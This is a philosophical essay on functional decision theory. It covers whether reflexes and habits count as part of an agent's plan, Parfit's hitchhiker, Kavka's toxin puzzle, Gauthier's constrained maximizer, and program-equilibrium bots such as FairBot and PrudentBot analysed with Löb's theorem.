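If an agent doesn't have to adopt something for it to count as part of her plan, reflexes might count too. On a wide reading of FDT, the plan is everything the agent would do for each input, including reflexes, so she compares whole tables of bodily behaviour when she compares plans. On a narrow reading, the plan is only what her deliberating procedure returns. She then treats a reflex as a fixed fact, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, and takes it into account without varying it. Deliberation in this sense can be fast or unconscious. A chess master who sees a good move at once is still responding to the position and to what she wants, since she would have moved differently if she had wanted to lose.

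The FDT equation supports the narrow reading. The agent intervenes on the output of FDT, and her act is a separate variable, so other arrows can also lead to it. In Fiona's graph for the smoking lesion problem, one such arrow comes from the lesion, which she holds fixed.

Most of what Yudkowsky and Soares write suggests that an automatic response is not part of the plan. They describe a decision function as a collection of rules and methods that takes beliefs and goals and selects an action, whereas a blink depends on neither beliefs nor goals. When Fiona considers outputting "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, she reasons that her body "almost surely" takes one box, which allows that her body might not do what she decides. Choosing a policy instead of a single act doesn't change this, because the agent still selects her act by applying the policy to her inputs.

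Another of their examples, the cosmic ray problem, includes such a slip. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that it has, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If Eve, who follows EDT, expects to take the $1, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck her, so she takes the $1. Fiona takes the $100 because she compares the results of her procedure's possible outputs, and the output doesn't affect whether a ray strikes. A reflex is like a cosmic ray that strikes whenever a certain stimulus appears.

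Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need binding commitments because they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". This seems to favour the wide reading, but it is true only of dispositions that work through an agent's decisions. The predispositions in their model of Newcomb's problem are those of a one-boxer and a two-boxer, which an agent can acquire just by deciding. Reflexes are predispositions too, and if the phrase covered them, an agent who followed FDT could stop blinking at will. Their stronger claim, that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, needs the same restriction, because an agent with a harmful reflex might gladly pay to have her hands tied.

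In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett discusses where the decision process ends and the rest of the agent begins, for a causal theory related to FDT in which the agent chooses a policy. Barnett takes the policy to be a physical thing, the earliest system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer this is its original source code, and for a human it is some collection of neurons. But in the smoking lesion problem, the lesion also influences whether a person smokes, so one could ask why it isn't part of her policy. If it were, she would treat herself as choosing whether to have the lesion, and would give up smoking without any benefit. Barnett thinks that the lesion is intuitively just an influence on the policy, but finds the general question of where to draw the line "worryingly arbitrary".

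The offer of $1,000 suggests a less arbitrary test. A response belongs to the plan to the extent that a different outcome of the agent's deliberation would have changed it. The blink fails this test, the resolution passes, and the habit of locking the door passes whenever she is paying attention. The test works less well for cravings than for reflexes, which bypass deliberation altogether. The smoking lesion changes how much the agent values smoking, so it affects what she does through her deliberation.

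### A reflex that grabs the money

An agent can have partial control over a response, and we can quantify how much. Suppose Fiona faces the standard Newcomb's problem, but with probability *r* the sight of cash triggers a reflex that makes her hands grab both boxes, whatever she has decided. Otherwise, she acts on her decision. She can't tell in advance whether the reflex will occur.

Suppose first that the predictor forecasts what Fiona's body will do, reflex included. The predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not the reflex fires, and must therefore know something Fiona doesn't, such as the state of certain nerves. If Fiona decides to one-box, she does so with chance 1 − *r* and gets $990,000 on average, but with chance *r* she grabs both boxes and gets $11,000 on average. If she decides to two-box, she gets $11,000 on average whether or not the reflex fires.

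Gain from deciding to one-box = (1 − *r*) × ($990,000 − $11,000) = (1 − *r*) × $979,000

Now suppose that the predictor examines only the nerves that control the reflex, and fills box B if she finds that the reflex won't fire. Fiona's decision has no bearing on what is in the box. Her decision matters only when the reflex doesn't fire, and then taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000.

Gain from deciding to two-box = (1 − *r*) × $1,000

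| Chance that the reflex fires | Predictor forecasts the body: gain from deciding to one-box | Predictor reads only the reflex: gain from deciding to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.3 | $685,300 | $700 |
| 0.9 | $97,900 | $100 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

A stronger reflex makes Fiona's decision matter less, but it never changes which decision is better. The advice depends on whether the predictor's forecast varies with her decision.

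The wide reading leads to a bad decision when the predictor reads only the reflex. Fiona would compare a table on which her body always takes one box with a table on which it always takes two. A body that always takes one box has no grabbing reflex, so the predictor would have filled box B. Fiona would therefore decide to one-box, although deciding doesn't rid her of the reflex. With *r* at 0.3, this costs her $700 on average. She makes the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking to avoid having the lesion. This is a strong objection to the wide reading as an account of what an agent should vary.

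The wide table still determines how much Fiona can expect to win. If the predictor forecasts her body and *r* is 0.3, Fiona gets $696,300 on average by deciding to one-box, whereas someone without the reflex gets $990,000. No decision she makes in front of the boxes can close that gap. Before the predictor makes her forecast, Fiona should be willing to pay up to $293,700 for a restraint that lets her take only box B.

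Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, criticises classical decision theory for overlooking cases like this, in which an agent may be unable to perform an act, or even to try. The FDT equation can handle them because the agent evaluates an output, and her model includes the risk that her body won't follow it. But the equation gives the right answer only if she knows about the reflex and her model has an arrow from it to her act.

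### Parfit's hitchhiker

Some reflexes reveal a person's plans, which matters in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use this problem to show FDT doing better than both of its rivals. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

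Once an agent who follows CDT or EDT has reached the city, she sees nothing to gain by paying. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave her in the desert. Fiona pays, and this policy costs her $10,990 on average, because she pays $1,000 in 99% of cases and the driver wrongly abandons her in the other 1%. A policy of refusing would cost her $990,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem equivalent to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the figures support this, since subtracting each cost from $1,001,000 gives the $990,010 and $11,000 from the transparent boxes.

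Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how the driver detects lies. Suppose the driver watches Fiona's face, and people flush when they lie. Fiona can't decide not to flush, so on the narrow reading of "plan" the flush isn't part of hers, but it still depends on her plan. If she would refuse to pay in the city, and knows this, then her promise to pay is a lie and she flushes. Her graph therefore has a path from her output in the city, through her knowledge of what she would do there, to her face in the desert. When she supposes that she would refuse, she also supposes that she flushes and that the driver leaves without her.

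If Fiona flushes only because of the heat, the driver's decision doesn't depend on whether she would pay, so paying gains her nothing. Under FDT, she should then keep the $1,000 if she cares only about her own payoff.

Detecting lies also differs from predicting acts. A hitchhiker might sincerely expect to pay but panic in crowds and run off as soon as she reached the city. A driver who only checked whether she was lying would give her a free ride, while one who predicted that she would run would leave her behind. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by assuming that agents who would refuse to pay are smart enough to know it.

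### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in 1983 in which an agent can earn money for an intention alone. A billionaire offers her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she gets the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks. She may not use tricks such as hypnosis to give herself the intention. By the afternoon, she will have no reason to drink. If she already knows that she won't drink, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

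Van Hees and Roy see a tension here between requiring an agent's intentions to be consistent with her acts and requiring her to maximise her payoff. They argue that an ideal agent's intentions normally add nothing to a decision model that already contains her plans of action, except to break ties. This holds only if intentions have no effects apart from the acts they lead to, but the billionaire offers a million dollars for the intention itself.

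Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the puzzle, so we have to infer what FDT recommends. The answer depends on how the intention at midnight relates to the agent's table. If forming an intention is a separate output, her table has one line for midnight and another for the afternoon. The best table is then "intend to drink" followed by "don't drink", which earns the full million without the illness. Kavka argued that nobody can knowingly follow a table like this, because people can't form intentions just by deciding that it would pay to have them.

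Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a mathematical model in which the agent has four options, including intending to drink the toxin and truthfully saying so. A lie detector then judges what she says. He finds that following the model would lead her to act irrationally, and he thinks this failure reveals something about what intentions are.

Suppose instead that her intention reflects what she will do, as the hitchhiker's flush does. Let *s* be the chance that the billionaire's verdict on her intention matches what she does in the afternoon, and count the illness as a loss of $1,000.

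- Drinking: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000
- Not drinking: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000

Drinking is better when *s* is above 50.05%, which is also the threshold for one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem. Kavka's detector is perfect, while Wapner estimates that current lie detection is 70–80% accurate. If the agent knows what she will do and the detector is right 75% of the time, drinking is better by $499,000. In this version of the puzzle, she should drink according to FDT.

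Bratman's theory leads to the opposite answer. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman rejects two views of when a person should stick to an intention. On the "resolution" view, she sticks to it even if she now ranks her options differently, which he thinks is too restrictive. On the "sophistication" view, she follows her current ranking, which doesn't explain why she should resist a temptation that looks best at the moment. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman appeals instead to how she would later look back on her choice. She would regret giving in to temptation, but she would also regret drinking the toxin, because she already had the money. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that anticipated regret resolves the toxin puzzle and finds this solution particularly compelling. The agent then shouldn't drink, and if she knows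 this in advance, she can't form the intention to drink and doesn't get paid.

But whether she regrets drinking depends on what she thinks would have happened otherwise. If, lying ill in bed, she thinks she could have had the million without drinking, she will regret it. Fiona thinks that if she had been going to refuse, she would not have had the intention or the money, so she has nothing to regret. Like the appeal to dominance in Newcomb's problem, an appeal to regret therefore supports Bratman's answer only if one already imagines the alternative as he does.

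The billionaire also treats reflexes differently from a predictor who forecasts what the agent's body will do. Suppose the agent's throat has a 30% chance of closing whenever she tries to drink the toxin. She can still intend to drink it, just as people intend to catch trains they might miss, and if she intends to, the billionaire owes her the million whether or not she swallows. A predictor who paid only agents expected to swallow would usually withhold the money in the cases where her throat was going to close. If the agent knew that her throat would close every time, she could intend only to try.

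### Training a habit

Kavka has to forbid hypnosis because an agent could otherwise turn herself into someone who drinks the toxin automatically. She can deliberate about hypnosis or training as she would about any other act. Whether she should acquire a reflex is a separate question from what she should do once she has it.

Fiona's grabbing reflex shows how far the two answers can differ. Suppose she can take a course that lowers *r* from 0.3 to 0.1 before the predictor examines her. If the predictor forecasts her body, the course is worth 0.2 × $979,000 = $195,800. If the predictor reads only the reflex, the course raises the chance that box B is full from 0.7 to 0.9, which is worth $200,000. She should pay for the course in both cases. But if the predictor reads only the reflex, she should then calmly decide to take both boxes, because that decision doesn't affect whether box B is full.

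Carl, who follows CDT, gains nothing by removing a grabbing reflex if the predictor forecasts what his body will do, because he will decide to two-box anyway. Before the forecast, however, he would pay up to $979,000 for a reflex that made him take only box B, which would serve the same purpose as the binding resolution in the original problem. After the predictor left, he would pay to have that reflex removed.

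Regular behaviour can arise without training. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who would need a few dozen gym visits to get fit, and who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a visit at $1,000. In this position, Carl always skips, because he thinks going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make him go in future. Fiona sees she will face a similar decision next week, assumes she will decide it the same way, and goes. Her visits would look like a habit to an observer, but she makes the decision afresh every week.

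Carl may be giving up too easily, because a visit can be worth making even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for later ones. If it helps to form a habit, and so raises his chance of getting fit by more than 0.1 percentage points, it is worth more than the $1,000 he gets from skipping, leaving aside the cost of later visits. Fiona could use a habit too, because her reasoning assumes that her decisions don't differ in any relevant way from week to week. A cold or a party invitation changes the input, and she might then decide to skip. A habit could get her to the gym in some of those weeks.

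Once she has the habit, it works like the lookup table that an engineer filled in by running mergesort. It repeats the answers her deliberation gave while she was training it, so it depends on what her decision function returned *then* and needn't change with what the function returns now. If her doctor tells her to rest an injured knee, she may still find herself walking to the gym on Friday. When she considers on Monday whether to keep up the routine, Friday's automatic walk is part of what she is choosing. When she is halfway there on Friday, she takes the automatic walk as given and can only decide whether to turn round.

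## Can a plan refer to itself or to another agent's plan?

The arrival of Friday triggers the habit of walking to the gym. Other dispositions have triggers that themselves involve dispositions, such as "I cooperate if and only if you would cooperate with someone disposed as I am." To check this condition, an agent has to know how the other person would respond to her, and his response may depend on hers in the same way. The disposition may not determine what either of them does, although it looks ideal for a prisoner's dilemma because two people who had it could cooperate without fear of losing out to a defector.

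### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier made such a disposition central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest. A "straightforward maximizer" always does what gets her the most in her situation, so she defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, a disposition to behave morally with "those similarly disposed" brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with them. Straightforward maximizers do worse because people who recognise them exclude them from profitable arrangements. Gauthier also holds that it is rational to *act* on the disposition when the time comes, which is a separate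 and disputed step.

Gauthier's argument works best if people can see how others are disposed to act. Sobel examines the argument for fully transparent agents and notes that Gauthier has them choose a disposition to choose actions. This is close to choosing a policy in FDT.

It is hard to define "similarly disposed" without circularity. Suppose Ann and Ben are transparent constrained maximizers. Ann will cooperate if Ben is the kind of person who cooperates with constrained maximizers. To know whether he is, she has to know whether he would cooperate with her, which depends on whether she is the kind of person who cooperates with people like him. Each disposition is defined by the other, so a critic can object that neither has any content of its own.

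Suppose Ann is disposed to cooperate if and only if Ben does, and Ben is disposed to cooperate if and only if Ann does. Both dispositions are satisfied if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect. Now suppose Ben is instead disposed to cooperate if and only if Ann defects. Then no combination of acts satisfies both dispositions. A condition of this form can therefore leave the act open or demand something impossible.

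Gauthier could reply that a constrained maximizer acts on her *estimate* of what the other person will do, which may come from his reputation. People usually rely on such estimates, and doing so avoids the circularity whenever the evidence is independent of the disposition. This reply doesn't help transparent agents, who look directly at each other's dispositions and find the same clause in both.

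### Mutual simulation and self-defeating predictions

Suppose that Ann and Ben each write a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are those of the psychological twins: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. The obvious way to program "I cooperate if and only if you would cooperate with me" is to run the other program and copy its answer:

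```
Mirror(opponent):
    answer = opponent(Mirror)
    return answer
```

Mirror can mention itself because, by Kleene's theorem, a program can contain its own text. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if Ann and Ben both submit Mirror, Ann's program starts running Ben's, which starts running Ann's, and so on for ever, so neither program cooperates or defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out this regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). A table of Mirror's acts against each opponent would therefore have no entry for Mirror itself.

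A different problem arises when a contrarian hears the predictor's forecast before he chooses between Newcomb's boxes. He takes both boxes if he hears "one box", and one box if he hears "two boxes". His policy is complete, because it gives an act for each announcement, but no predictor can announce a true forecast to him. A predictor could still be right about him if she kept her forecast to herself, as long as his policy also specified what he does when he hears nothing.

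Now suppose he has to work out the correct forecast himself and do the opposite. No output can satisfy this instruction, because it would have to differ from itself. If he tries to follow it by simulating himself, he never finishes.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a related program, AntiBot, that does finish. AntiBot searches all proofs up to a fixed length *k* for one showing that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so its conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. This reasoning shows what AntiBot does, but no proof short enough for its search to find could do so.

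No program that always halts can cooperate "if and only if you would cooperate with me" against every opponent, because someone can write an opponent that runs the program and does the opposite. The program then cooperates exactly when its opponent defects. A workable version of Gauthier's disposition therefore has to give up part of the condition. It should keep the "only if" half, which protects against defectors.

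### Comparing source code

The simplest way out of the circle is to look at the other program's text without running it. The economist R. Preston McAfee proposed this in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz, who coined the term "program equilibrium", in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting program CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text is identical to this text, cooperate
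    otherwise, defect
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate, and comparing their texts takes only as long as reading them. Neither author can gain by switching to another program, because if Ann submits CliqueBot and Ben submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most $1,000. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the proof of such an equilibrium into showing that the programs cooperate with each other and showing that no player can gain by deviating.

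CliqueBot is fragile because it takes "similarly disposed" as literally as possible. In Filan's *49* (2026), the forty-ninth episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that an extra space would break the scheme. So would writing "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", although this looks like the same instruction. Each program would read a text different from its own and defect, leaving both authors with $1,000. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

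The rewritten program computes a different function from CliqueBot. CliqueBot outputs "cooperate" when its input is its own text and "defect" for every other input. Rearranging a program's steps usually leaves its function unchanged, but here it changes the text that the program checks for, so the rewritten program outputs "cooperate" for a different input.

Ann could add a list of other acceptable texts, but she would then have to decide in advance which programs to cooperate with and do all the relevant reasoning herself. Looser checks can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

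### How FairBot escapes the circle

Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program that reasons about what its opponent will do. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because we can encode their texts as numbers. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it satisfies the "only if" half of the condition. But when FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with that rule.

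Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 decides between them. Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of P in PA". We might expect PA to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, it proves this only where it can also prove P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P" (□L → P). Assume that PA proves □P → P.

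1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable as well, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, then □L is also provable, because PA can check a proof that exists.
3. From these two proofs we get a proof of P. So □L → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, and PA can carry out all the reasoning that led to it. So PA proves L.
6. PA can therefore prove □L, and then, by step 4, P.

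We can now apply the theorem to two FairBots, possibly in different programming languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows, and PA can prove every line:

1. □B → A, because FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
2. □A → B, for the same reason.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
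4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first three lines.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate. None of the first four lines assumes that either program cooperates. Line 4 is only the conditional "if our cooperation is provable, we cooperate", and Löb's theorem then gives a proof that both cooperate. The result is credited to Vladimir Slepnev, who showed it in an unpublished draft.

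The same argument can't show that the two FairBots defect. A FairBot defects when there is *no* proof that the other cooperates. Even if PA proved that FairBot 2 defects, it could prove that FairBot 1 defects only by also proving that there is no proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. That would require PA to prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The outcome therefore depends on what the program searches for. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. We can show this by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the derivation. The circular condition allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each program reaches the outcome it tries to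 prove.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, since it gives up $1,000 with no benefit in return. They compare this to someone with a cold who feels obliged to infect her friends in return for the virus not making her sicker. Their PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

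For the second test, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that PA is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA alone can't establish this. The test also makes PrudentBot's choice depend on how its opponent would treat a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs some such test if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with the constant cooperator. Their result covers programs whose acts depend only on what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour.

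### Bounded proofs

As written, FairBot isn't really a program. No procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, so an unlimited search might never end. A bounded FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. It always halts, but it's unclear whether two copies still cooperate, because the proof might seem to need an endless regress (program 1 proves that program 2 proves that program 1 proves, and so on) that wouldn't fit into any fixed length.

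Andrew Critch settled this in 2019 by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem implies that two bounded FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The proof they find is finite because a self-referring sentence, like L above, replaces the endless series of nested claims.

For this result, Critch and his co-authors assumed a proof system with certain properties but didn't specify one. Duclaux and colleagues have since defined a particular system and verified their theorems, including the bounded FairBot's cooperation with its copy, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They prove theorems about how the programs behave rather than run the proof searches, because searching through all proofs up to a useful length would be impractical.

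They also settle what happens when a bounded FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit, which Critch and his co-authors had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's text gives CupodBot. The proof system's rules are the same for both words, so the swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping the words in both programs therefore swaps both acts. It also turns each program into the other, so FairBot and CupodBot must act differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*.

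Other pairs remain unsolved. In one, the bounded FairBot plays an opponent that defects against CupodBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else. This opponent cooperates with FairBot, but only because its own search for a match fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most *k* characters that another search of length *k* has failed. Such proofs don't always exist, because AntiBot would be contradictory if they did. Whether one exists here depends on an open problem about how long a proof a proof system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. FairBot's output against this opponent is fixed for every *k*, but nobody knows what it is for large *k*.

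### Simulation with a way out

Mirror can also escape its regress without any logic. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gives each program a small chance ε of cooperating outright:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each may simulate the other, which may start another simulation, until one of the runs cooperates outright, as each does with probability ε. The run that started it copies this answer, and so on back to the beginning, so both programs cooperate. The chain has exactly *n* runs, counting the original program, with probability (1 − ε)^(*n* − 1) × ε, and its average length is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and only about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100. An endless chain is conceivable but has probability zero.

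Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The case where the program cooperates outright corresponds to the first round. If it defected in that case instead, two copies would always defect, because each would copy a defection back along the chain. Two programs that both match their opponent can therefore reach opposite results when each plays a copy of itself, as FairBot and CupodBot do.

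GroundedFairBot cooperates outright 5% of the time, even against a program that always defects, and gets nothing when it does. The defector gets 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000 on average, far less than the $1,000,000 it would get by cooperating. An opponent also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. In general, submitting GroundedFairBot is an equilibrium if ε isn't too large. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, ε can be as high as 2/3, and only one of the two programs needs an ε above zero.

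The same note covers whether these different programs would cooperate with each other. FairBot and GroundedFairBot do. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates with it. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if GroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable, GroundedFairBot cooperates, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable. PrudentBot also cooperates with GroundedFairBot if PrudentBot's test allows for GroundedFairBot's small chance of cooperating with a defector. CliqueBot defects against all of them, and they defect against it, except when GroundedFairBot cooperates outright.

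This answers part of the charge against Gauthier. Ann and Ben can be "similarly disposed" in the way that matters without sharing a text or even a method. For example, one can search for proofs while the other runs simulations.

With three players, the simple method usually never finishes. If each program has to simulate both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, then with ε = 0.05 each run starts 1.9 more on average and has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of levels of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened version, so the simulation eventually ends. These programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player more than the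 others could hold her down to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain all the payoffs that programs comparing source code can.

### Writing such a program is not following FDT

Mirror, FairBot, CupodBot and GroundedFairBot all seem to have the disposition "I cooperate if you would cooperate with me," but they behave differently from one another when each meets a copy of itself.

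| | Against its own copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Never halts | Cooperates | Defects |
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| CupodBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| GroundedFairBot (ε = 0.05) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |
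| Fiona (FDT) | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

A predictor who knew only that Ann "cooperates with those similarly disposed" couldn't forecast what Ann would do with a copy of herself. The predictor would also need to know which program Ann runs. For FDT, a self-referring disposition is therefore a well-defined plan only if it is a program with a determinate output, or determinate chances of each output, for every input it might face. Self-reference is harmless if the program meets this condition, but a description in words can sound complete without meeting it.

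Fiona's acts in the table match PrudentBot's, but she arrives at them differently. Filan points out that CliqueBot doesn't calculate expected utility, because its author wrote the rule directly into the code. The same is true of FairBot and PrudentBot, which never refer to the payoffs. If mutual defection paid $2,000,000 each, two PrudentBots would still cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, whereas Fiona and her twin would switch to defecting.

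People who submit these programs don't have to accept FDT either. Suppose Carl, who follows CDT, can submit a program and knows that his opponent has submitted FairBot. He gets $1,000 if he submits a program that always defects and $1,000,000 if he submits FairBot, because the text he submits *causes* the other program to cooperate. Carl therefore submits FairBot, just as he would accept a binding resolution to one-box before the predictor studied him. A cooperative program equilibrium doesn't show that he should cooperate with his twin when neither has submitted anything.

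Barasz and colleagues call their game analogous to Newcomb's problem and say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. They write that their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. They also call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and see no direct implications for people.

The results are more useful to FDT as a guide to what an opponent can learn about an agent. Suppose Fiona meets a bounded FairBot that can read her decision procedure. If she defects, FairBot can't prove that she cooperates, so each gets $1,000. If she cooperates, FairBot does too, as long as it finds a proof within its limit, which happens with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth *p* × $1,000,000, which is better than $1,000 whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,000. But *p* may be much lower. Cooper and colleagues warn that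 it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a program as opaque as a large neural network. GroundedFairBot needs no proof, since it can run Fiona's procedure. She gets $1,000,000 by cooperating with it and $51,000 on average by defecting.

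## What if the predictor reads something other than the decision procedure?

FairBot and GroundedFairBot respond to what Fiona's decision procedure would return. People who predict a stranger's choices rarely have such good evidence. They may know where she comes from, how she has chosen before, or only what impression she made in a brief meeting. Such weak evidence can be enough for a Newcomb-type case because, with the usual payoffs, the predictor only needs to be right slightly more than half the time. FDT's advice then depends on how the evidence is connected to her choice.

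### Where the correlation comes in

Philosophers classify Newcomb-type cases partly by their payoffs and partly by the causal structure that makes the act correlate with the state of the world. They classify decision theories by where in that structure the agent imagines an intervention. We can picture the structure as a chain. A person's background, including her genes and upbringing, shapes her decision procedure, which returns an output that normally moves her body. A predictor can read any link in the chain or interfere with it.

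| How the predictor works | Box B if only the act changed | Box B if the procedure's output changed | Box B if the background changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a gene | Same | Same | Could differ |
| Runs a model of the procedure | Same | Differs | Could differ |
| Watches the act, then fills the box | Differs | Differs | Could differ |
| Fills the box at random, then makes the agent choose to match | Same | Same | Same |

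Carl decides by the second column, Fiona decides by the third, and a parent who could select a child's genes would use the fourth. Some theories allow several points of intervention, even when their verdicts conflict. For example, it might be best to be a one-boxer and also best to take both boxes.

In the last row, the correlation arises at the act. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) calls such cases non-standard, because the predictor makes her forecast come true instead of foreseeing what the agent will decide. It argues that cases involving genes are equivalent to these, and that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only about genuine prediction. If so, gene cases can't discredit one-boxing in the standard problem. FDT also separates the two kinds of case, but by whether the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. That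 seems a better criterion, since a gene may shape how someone deliberates without overriding their decision.

### Genes, eye colour and nationality

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Ninety-nine percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Fiona has blue eyes and knows how the predictor works, so she takes both boxes. Setting her function's output to "one-box" wouldn't change her eye colour, so it wouldn't put anything in box B.

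To compare this with the standard problem, suppose that half the population has brown eyes and that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box. A predictor who fills B for brown-eyed people is then right 99% of the time. If neither agent knows her own eye colour, Fiona still takes both boxes, while Eve treats one-boxing as a sign of brown eyes and takes one. But if Eve sees in a mirror that her eyes are blue, she knows that B is empty and also takes both boxes, so the two theories disagree about such a cue only while the agent doesn't know it.

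The example is hard to reconcile with Levinstein and Soares's claim that Death's decision depends on the agent's algorithm if he is reliable, "regardless of the means he employs". The predictor who reads eye colour is reliable across the population, but not about Fiona in the relevant sense, because he would forecast two-boxing whichever act her function returned. Levinstein and Soares add in a footnote that one can partly infer dependence from the agent's conditional probabilities. For example, once Fiona sees her eye colour in the mirror, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B. If the predictor had simulated her instead, her choice would still be informative after she learned any ordinary fact about her background, unless that fact already settled what her procedure returns.

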